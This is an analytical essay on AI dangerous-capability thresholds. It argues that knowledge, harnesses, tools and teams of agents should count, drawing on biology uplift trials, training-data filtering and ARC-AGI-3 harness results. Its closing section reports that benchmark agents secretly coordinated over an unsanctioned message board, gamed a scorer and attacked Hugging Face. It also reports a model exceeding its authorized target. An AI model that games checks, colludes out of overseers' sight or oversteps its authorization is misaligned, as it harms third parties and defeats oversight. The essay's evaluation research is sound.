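*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* would exclude knowledge from risk assessment. It is an online post by a participant in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, who describes it as an initial version that took 30 to 60 minutes and invites criticism. The post divides every task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities, and recommends focusing on the cognitive ones. It argues that physical capabilities are fairly easy to control and that "knowledge alone cannot lead to risk" because someone or something has to act on it.

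The method starts with lists of risks and of 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities. For every combination of capabilities, analysts ask which risks it could enable, setting aside any knowledge or physical ability those risks also require. Developers could then set thresholds on the dangerous combinations before any model can carry out the harmful task.

Fifteen capabilities have 32,767 possible combinations, which a team with AI help could perhaps check. Fifty have about 10^15, which would take about 36 million years to check at one per second. The post suggests handling this by starting with the most serious risks, but analysts would then choose combinations by intuition, which the method was meant to avoid.

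Knowledge alone can't cause harm, but neither can reasoning alone, so this doesn't justify excluding knowledge from a threshold. In cases of misuse, knowledge may be the one component the user lacks. Assuming that all knowledge is available is a cautious way to assess a model that reasons well, but it would overlook a model that reasons at an ordinary level and knows a great deal.

### Public facts, rare facts and know-how

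"Knowledge" covers at least three things, and the argument that it is public applies to some better than others. Public facts are in textbooks or well-known papers. Rare facts are in unpublished data or in specialist papers that a novice would not know to look for. People seldom write down practical know-how, such as how to recognize healthy cells under a microscope or notice that a sample has gone wrong, and usually learn it by watching someone and practising.

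The argument is strongest for public facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that if a search tool can find some harmful information, a person could use the same tool without the model. But a person who can find a document may not know they need it or be able to understand it. The argument is weaker for rare facts, and it may fail for know-how if a model has pieced together from thousands of passing remarks something that no single document explains.

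### What the knowledge tests measure

The biology part of the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark mostly tests knowledge of facts. Experts wrote four-option multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic methods. The answers are harmless in themselves, but knowing them tends to go with having more dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stress that the benchmark doesn't directly measure the ability to cause biological harm.

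It is also easy to guess. Random choices would score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its score is:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

A model that scores 50% knows a third of the answers if it guesses the rest at random, but only about 7% if it picks the longest option for the rest. The researchers therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

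The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring know-how, because it tests the ability to give practical help with difficult virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. A good score is hard to get by luck, because test-takers have to pick out every correct statement in a list. Someone marking statements at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting a list of four right and a 1 in 1,024 chance with a list of ten.

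Even so, this is know-how that experts managed to put into words. Neither test shows whether a person could carry out the advice, which is what an uplift trial is designed to measure.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological science.

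The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training and four hours of training in using language models, but no instruction in the techniques. They could try each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

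| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. They seemed to help with growing cells, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining the tasks in an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

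The main result is weak evidence that models don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have found no significant effect 64% of the time if the doubling was real, and about 95% of the time if models made no difference. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now favor "no difference" by only about three to two. The evidence against a tripling is stronger. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting one, so the same reasoning gives odds of about seven to two against it.

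The models included Claude Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied its higher biological safeguards. The trial suggests that the average novice gained only modestly from such models, so those safeguards may have been unnecessary at the time. But the result is too uncertain to justify omitting them, given how much harm a missed danger could do. The trial also simplified some of the work and left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show that even the successful novices could complete a real project.

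### Larger gains at the computer

Zhang and colleagues ran their study entirely on computers and found a much larger effect. Ten of their 57 novices came from fields such as English and philosophy. These ten answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and typically did one long task each, either with models or without. The eight sets of tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

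Access to models multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold, which is the better figure to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts with the internet but no models scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores.

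These results are evidence against the idea that public knowledge adds nothing, because both groups could search the web, yet the group without models found few of the answers. On one long virology problem, however, the group without models outscored the group with them, 58.2% to 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper on which that problem depended. The researchers suggest that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate this result, but it fits the view that a model adds least when the user already has the right document.

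The study has weaknesses. The participants knew whether they had a model, a few found some test questions online, and only ten people answered most of the written questions. Some had experience evaluating language models, so ordinary novices might gain less from a model.

### Why a model's knowledge may not reach the laboratory

On a written test, a participant can copy the model's answer and be marked correct, yet models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, novices also had to carry out the advice, notice mistakes and keep going for days.

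Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark results and the results of their trial. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and supply the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Novices may also use models less effectively than they could. Forty percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, though using the models more did not predict success at growing cells.

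Time may be another reason, since the laboratory group without models had up to 156 hours to learn from ordinary sources, much longer than anyone spent on a written task. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Growing cells is supposed to depend on know-how learned from a mentor, yet more than half the participants without models managed it. So even know-how can be partly public if someone has filmed it.

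The models' mistakes also mattered. When participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. The models had scored well on biology benchmarks, but their knowledge was not reliable for this task.

A high knowledge score is therefore a reason to investigate uplift, but it can't show that uplift exists. The link between knowledge and performance is stronger in people. Job knowledge was the best predictor of performance in Hunter's data, probably because a worker who knows the job has usually done it. A low score is stronger evidence that the model would give novices little help, provided the model didn't deliberately underperform and the attacker can't supply the missing facts.

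Uplift trials take too long to replace knowledge tests. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and today's models are far more capable than those they tested. A developer can run a knowledge test in a day and could use the score to decide when an uplift trial is urgent. If the score is high, the developer could add safeguards before the trial is finished.

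### Knowing and refusing

A model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used chemistry and biology questions to separately measure 12 commercial models' knowledge, their resistance to persistent requests, and the usefulness of any harmful answers they gave. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and correlations among the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every company's models, but resistance improved in only some.

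Jin and colleagues conclude that a knowledge score used alone overstates risk. That is right for comparing finished products, but a developer applies a capability threshold earlier, when deciding whether a model needs safeguards at all. If the developer lowered its estimate of the model's ability because the model refuses harmful requests, it could conclude that refusals are unnecessary. The model's resistance to such requests should count later, when the developer judges whether the safeguards are good enough. That resistance may also be weak in practice, since 90% of the novices who used models in Zhang's study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

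Refusals offer even less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and train it to stop refusing. Developers of such models therefore have a stronger reason to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start.

### Keeping knowledge out of training

In 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that removing a dangerous capability from a model had "so far remained elusive technically" and might damage useful abilities. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning the material. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about potentially dangerous biology.

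The filter works in two stages. A program flags any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list, and a small language model then checks whether each flagged document is about the unwanted topics. The stricter version skips the second stage and removes everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

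The filtered models did about as well as chance on the version of WMDP without visible options, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, they had much less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo a rival technique, which scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous topics. That technique had hidden knowledge that the filtered models never acquired.

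But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on a new set of biology questions. Adding the scrambling technique largely prevented this, but no defense they tested withstood supplied passages combined with further training.

For public facts, filtering protects only against users who can't find or recognize the right document, and a model with a search tool could do both for them. Filtering should protect better against misuse of rare facts, and better still against misuse of know-how that no document contains. Larger models might also infer some missing facts from general biology, and experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't show how often.

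### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking in October 2026, on a far larger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

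Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
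| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The version trained with the security data scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and removing that data reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker who needs one particular target. But the released model is still far better at these tasks than its predecessor.

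Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do and correct a failed attempt has most of the skills needed to write an exploit. The test also supplies the source code and a short hint, so the model doesn't have to remember the flaw. But K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it may have kept security knowledge from it, and Moonshot's filter may have missed some material. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

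Biology may be easier to filter. A model cannot deduce the results of an experiment it has never read about, whereas a good programmer can often work out an attack from the code. Differences between the two studies could also exaggerate the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training and tested with factual questions, while Moonshot filtered later and tested a practical skill.

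Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with models that are already available. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This resembles the argument from public knowledge and has a similar weakness, because an attacker can't use a closed model as freely as one on their own computer. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when the British and American AI testing institutes evaluated it. Moonshot's rule also raises the permitted level whenever a competitor releases something stronger.

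### What to test when knowledge counts

Counting knowledge toward a threshold gives developers a regulatory reason to remove it, as the two versions of K3.1 Pro show. If the removed data taught mainly security knowledge, the versions would count as equally dangerous under a threshold based on reasoning alone, and Moonshot would have had no regulatory reason to remove the data.

It also creates an opportunity for evasion. A developer could filter its training data, pass a test of recall and avoid safeguards, although any user could paste in the missing pages. So evaluators should run the same tasks with and without the relevant documents. A large gap between the two scores would mean that the model's danger depends on what the attacker can find, and a small gap would mean that filtering has achieved little. The right test depends on the kind of knowledge:

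| Knowledge | Available without the model? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Usually, if the attacker knows what to look for | Supply the documents, and measure what the model adds |
| Rare facts | Often not | Test what the model can recall |
| Practical know-how | Partly, through videos and practice | Measure what novices achieve in a laboratory |

Filtered models could also show how much of a model's uplift comes from knowledge. In a trial, some novices would use an ordinary model and others a filtered one that is otherwise identical:

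contribution of knowledge = V(person with ordinary model) − V(person with filtered model)

Everyone would have the same internet access, so the difference would exclude facts that people or the filtered model could look up.

Knowledge should also matter more for some thresholds than for others. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold in biology concern people who lack expertise, for whom a model's stored knowledge could be its most useful feature. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology concerns new agents, for which no instructions exist yet. Knowledge of related work would still help, but a high recall score should count for much less there than success on unpublished problems, such as those in OpenAI's SHP2 test.

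## Whether memory, tools and teams of agents should count

AI systems in ordinary use search for facts they lack and read their own notes from earlier work, and many also run code or hand work to other agents. Testing a model with very little supporting software may therefore give a different result from testing the system that people use. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. A threshold of 80% would have covered Astra only on the second result.

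### Workarounds for missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues take a strict view in their definition of AGI. They call it a "capability contortion" when an AI system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another.

The first is a very long context, the text a model can take into account at once. Developers fill it with whole codebases and records of earlier work because the model stores nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as using working memory in place of long-term memory. They object that it is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information.

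The second is external search. A model that consults a database before answering makes fewer factual errors, but Hendrycks and colleagues think searching hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experience. A database can partly make up for the first weakness, but they don't consider it a substitute for a memory that grows with use.

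"A Definition of AGI" warns that people who mistake workarounds for real abilities will misjudge how close AGI is. It compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Discounting workarounds makes sense if the question is whether an AI system has every ability of an educated adult, since a workaround may succeed on a task that takes an hour but fail on one that takes a month.

But the rule is hard to apply consistently. GPT-5 earned its 57% in "Auto" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering some questions. Written reasoning also uses a strength, producing text, to make up for a weakness, solving hard problems in one step, yet it gets credit. The amount of computation can't be the dividing line, because written reasoning takes a lot of it too. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the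 model's weights. Such a module would count and a file of notes would not, even if both let the model remember the same things equally well.

A tester who doubts that notes are good enough for long projects can test the system on one. If the notes prove inadequate, that is evidence that the system couldn't run an attack lasting weeks. But it is no reason to discount a shorter attack that succeeds, such as Astra's takeover of an operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

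### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. With the standard harness, a model can write and keep notes, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations.

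| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (thousands) | Adapter cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |

The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings. The gap between the standard and adapter scores is about 80 points at the low setting and 36 at the maximum. Moving from low to maximum raised the standard score by 45 points but the adapter score by less than one. More reasoning per move seems to help mainly when the model has to work out the same game repeatedly.

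The adapter cost less at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved, so its higher scores did not come from more computation. It also did very well with reasoning turned off. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the adapter's handling of long conversations probably explains much of the gain there.

OpenAI had found a similar gap in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems Sol had with the official harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth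 as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, so ARC Prize's own results for Astra are better evidence, but they support the same conclusion.

The gap has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The adapter raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, while replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra raised the best standard score by 7.6.

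The harness also affects which models a threshold would cover. Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness with 81.2%, slightly above the 79% that Mowshowitz gave. A threshold of 75% on the standard harness would cover Fable 5.2 and exempt GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, though both would be well over 75% with their adapters.

### Which score to use

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is half right, because the harness accounts for the difference between Astra's two scores, but the lower score came from a harness too. A language model does nothing until software sends it text, so a tester can only choose which harness to use.

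ARC Prize uses the standard score to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter score to show how well a model performs with the features designed for it. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which is a reasonable requirement for a claim about AGI.

The adapter score is more useful for a threshold because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so an attacker using those products would get the benefit automatically. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but a test of hacking or laboratory planning could understate a model's ability in the same way if its harness discarded the model's reasoning.

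But harnesses shouldn't all count equally. ARC Prize bars custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's makers had supplied strategies that worked only on the first game.

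A handmade harness is relevant to a threshold if the attacker in the threat model could build one. A team of experts might build one for a particular target, but a novice probably could not. The experts might also have succeeded without the model, which would make its uplift small. The provider adapter avoids both problems because it comes with the product and contains no strategy for any game.

Some tools are harder to classify because the model makes them itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and plan. For a maze game with guards, it started with a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code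 interpreter or scratch pad. That is fair when comparing Astra with people, but anyone who gives Astra an ordinary computer also gets the tools it can write, so evaluators should count those tools when they assess danger.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have debated a similar boundary in people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so Otto also knew the address before he looked. They rely on a principle of parity, which says that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also do so when it happens outside.

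They apply this only to some of the things a person might consult. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, uses it routinely, can find things in it easily and trusts what it contains. Under these conditions, there is a good case for counting the reasoning that Astra's adapter preserves as part of the system's memory. The case for counting a web search is weaker, because the results come from strangers and may be wrong.

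The main objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that something can be connected to a thought process without being part of it. A pencil helps someone do long division but doesn't do the mathematics. They add that human memory has characteristic patterns that notebooks lack, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best. On this view, Otto has a poor memory and a useful notebook, which is close to how Hendrycks and colleagues see a model with a search tool.

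A threshold doesn't have to settle this dispute, since both sides agree that Otto reaches the museum. But Otto, unlike Inga, needs a notebook to get there, and someone could take it away. Evaluators should therefore ask who controls a tool. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn off the model's search tool, so withholding the tool could be one of its safeguards. The company can't do this once someone has downloaded the model and connected it to their own tools.

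### What it means to have a capability

An account of ability is more directly useful here than an account of where the mind ends. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models have intentions, and they develop a more precise version of the account for language models.

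On this account, a model that fails a test because it refuses to answer or underperforms on purpose may still have the ability. A lucky guess doesn't show that a model has the ability, because the model couldn't reliably repeat the success.

The account doesn't specify what conditions the model should have when it tries. Philosophers distinguish a general ability from the opportunity to use it. Most of us would say that a pianist can play even if she has no piano tonight. Astra's standard score seems to reflect a missing opportunity as well as limits on its ability, since the same model could play almost every game once it kept its earlier reasoning. A threshold should concern the general ability, because an attacker can supply the missing conditions.

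It may also need a weaker standard of reliability than Harding and Sharadin's, since some attackers can keep trying until they succeed once. A developer could set a required success rate for each threat model, lower where a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker and higher where one mistake would end the attack.

### Calculators and extra time

People who design tests for humans have long had to decide which aids to allow. England's mathematics exams for 16-year-olds include one paper without a calculator and two with one. The American SAT allows a calculator throughout its mathematics section. Both policies are reasonable, because a calculator interferes with a test of arithmetic but not with a test of whether someone can set up an equation.

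The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional bodies publish, make this distinction for test-takers with disabilities. An accommodation removes an obstacle without changing what the test measures, while a modification changes what it measures. Reading the questions aloud is usually an accommodation in a mathematics test, but it is a modification in a reading test.

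To check whether help removes an obstacle or changes what a test measures, researchers can give the same help to everyone. If extra time helps students with a disability much more than other students, it has probably removed an obstacle. If it helps everyone equally, the test may partly measure speed, in which case extra time changes what it measures.

We can apply the same check to ARC-AGI-3. People already remember what they were thinking a move ago, so software that preserved their reasoning would add little to their scores. The adapter that does this for Astra added at least 36 points to its score. This difference suggests that the adapter is an accommodation. A code interpreter would probably help some people too, so it looks more like a modification.

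One could reasonably object that if the games are supposed to test whether a player can decide what to remember, software that does the remembering changes what they measure. ARC Prize's description of the test leaves this unclear. Its report on Astra lists exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, but Faisal says the organizers also count memory among the abilities involved.

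ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for people and AI systems. But the conditions aren't equal when a person can remember their earlier reasoning and an AI system starts each move without access to its own.

A test for a dangerous capability threshold should allow whatever an attacker would have, including any memory, tools or additional agents, because the threshold concerns what an AI system could do in the attacker's hands. This is closer to hiring an accountant than to setting a school exam. An employer would let applicants use a spreadsheet because they will have one at work, whereas an exam board withholds a calculator to find out what a pupil has learned.

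### Why evaluators use the strongest setup

Some thresholds are already worded on the assumption that the model has tools. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is one, so a test without tools would not show whether a model had reached it.

Strong elicitation also matters because a system can improve after release without any change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was the same model before and after OpenAI changed the harness. OpenAI had trained Sol and was still puzzled by the low score, and it had previously been surprised when an outside tester's generic harness discarded a model's reasoning. An outside evaluator who knows the model less well could easily make the same mistake.

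Such improvements also spread quickly. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%, using software that anyone can download and run offline. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's paper prize for a method that keeps a full record of what a model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code. An attacker could apply the same idea to other tasks.

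The relevant score for a threshold can be written as:

S = max V(model with *h*), over every harness *h* that an attacker could obtain

V is the success rate at the dangerous task or its proxy. An evaluator can try only some of the possible harnesses, so the highest V they measure may be lower than the best harness would achieve. A measured V below the threshold is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one above it is of danger. Developers can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level that worries them, or by testing again when better harnesses appear.

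The testing budget has a similar effect. ARC Prize's policy limits each test run to $10,000, though all 12 Astra runs in the table cost more than that. A nonprofit has to control its spending, but a threshold should reflect what an attacker could afford. If the assumed attacker is a government, a $10,000 limit would be much too low.

Trying many harnesses can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 harnesses on the same 25 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every one of them. The scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 69% on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a harness on one set of tasks and measuring the model's success rate on another. Luck can't explain the gap for Astra, whose lowest adapter score was 34 points above its highest standard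 score.

### When agents work together

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each supposedly isolated from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. No evaluator had planned to test for this behavior. Many of the agents had mistakenly received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They were trying to get the benchmark's automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

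The agents divided the work, and one acted as a coordinator, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, often passed on by other agents. Some agents ran experiments that could have caused them to fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that the agents could not have reached alone.

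Simple arithmetic shows how sharing information can have this effect. Suppose a project needs five separate discoveries, and each agent has a 10% chance of making each one. Assume the chances are independent and agents recognize a correct discovery when they see it. The table shows the probability that at least one agent ends up with all five.

| Number of agents | Working separately | Sharing discoveries |
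|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 97% |
| 700 | 0.7% | Almost 100% |

An evaluator who tested one agent would conclude that the project was out of reach. Running 700 separate attempts would barely change that conclusion, but 50 agents that shared their discoveries would almost certainly finish. The benefit of sharing would usually be smaller with real agents, because they also pass on mistakes and duplicate one another's work. It would be smaller, too, for a task that depends on one difficult step.

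The incident is strong evidence that agents can organize themselves on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much organizing added, because nobody ran the same number of isolated agents for comparison. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. The outcome depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems as well as on the agents' skill, since better isolation would have prevented the agents from meeting.

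Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. This is a problem for safety frameworks that rate each model separately, because a developer could correctly find that two models each fall below a threshold and still run them together in a group that crosses it.

One response would be to work out how much each model contributes by removing it from the group and measuring the change:

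contribution of a model = V(whole group) − V(group without that model)

This fails when models can replace each other. If either of two models could coordinate an attack, removing one leaves the group just as dangerous, so each appears to contribute nothing. A developer should instead rate the group and apply the required safeguards to every model that can join it.

When a claim is about a particular model's intelligence, it matters which model did the work. The AGI Society discusses a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model at OpenAI found the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. The AGI Society is right that this doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof. But if the project had been to build a weapon, the danger would have come from what the two models could do together.

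A threshold that counts teams of agents should limit the team to what the threat model allows. Without that limit, critics could say the threshold is meaningless, because a large enough group of weak models might eventually do almost anything. A criminal with $50,000 can run far fewer agents than a company with its own data centers. For internal use, the developer knows how many agents it runs at once and can test a group of that size, giving the agents a way to communicate.

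Even if a developer intends to keep its agents apart, it should first assess what they could do if they communicated, and then judge separately whether its isolation is good enough. Isolation is a safeguard, and it failed in July. Like a model's refusals, it should not lower the estimate of what the agents can do.

OpenAI has since added a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about what Astra tends to do, but it doesn't indicate that Astra lacks the ability to exceed its target, or show how Astra would behave after hundreds of other agents had already begun an attack and asked it to help.

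The right unit and setup therefore depend on the threat model:

| Threat model | What to assess | Setup for the test |
|---|---|---|
| A novice asks for advice | The novice and the product together | The product's normal search and memory |
| A skilled attacker downloads a model | The model with the attacker's software | The best harness and further training that the attacker could afford |
| A company's own agents act against it | The largest group the company runs | The agents' real tools and access, copied in a secure test environment, with a way to communicate |
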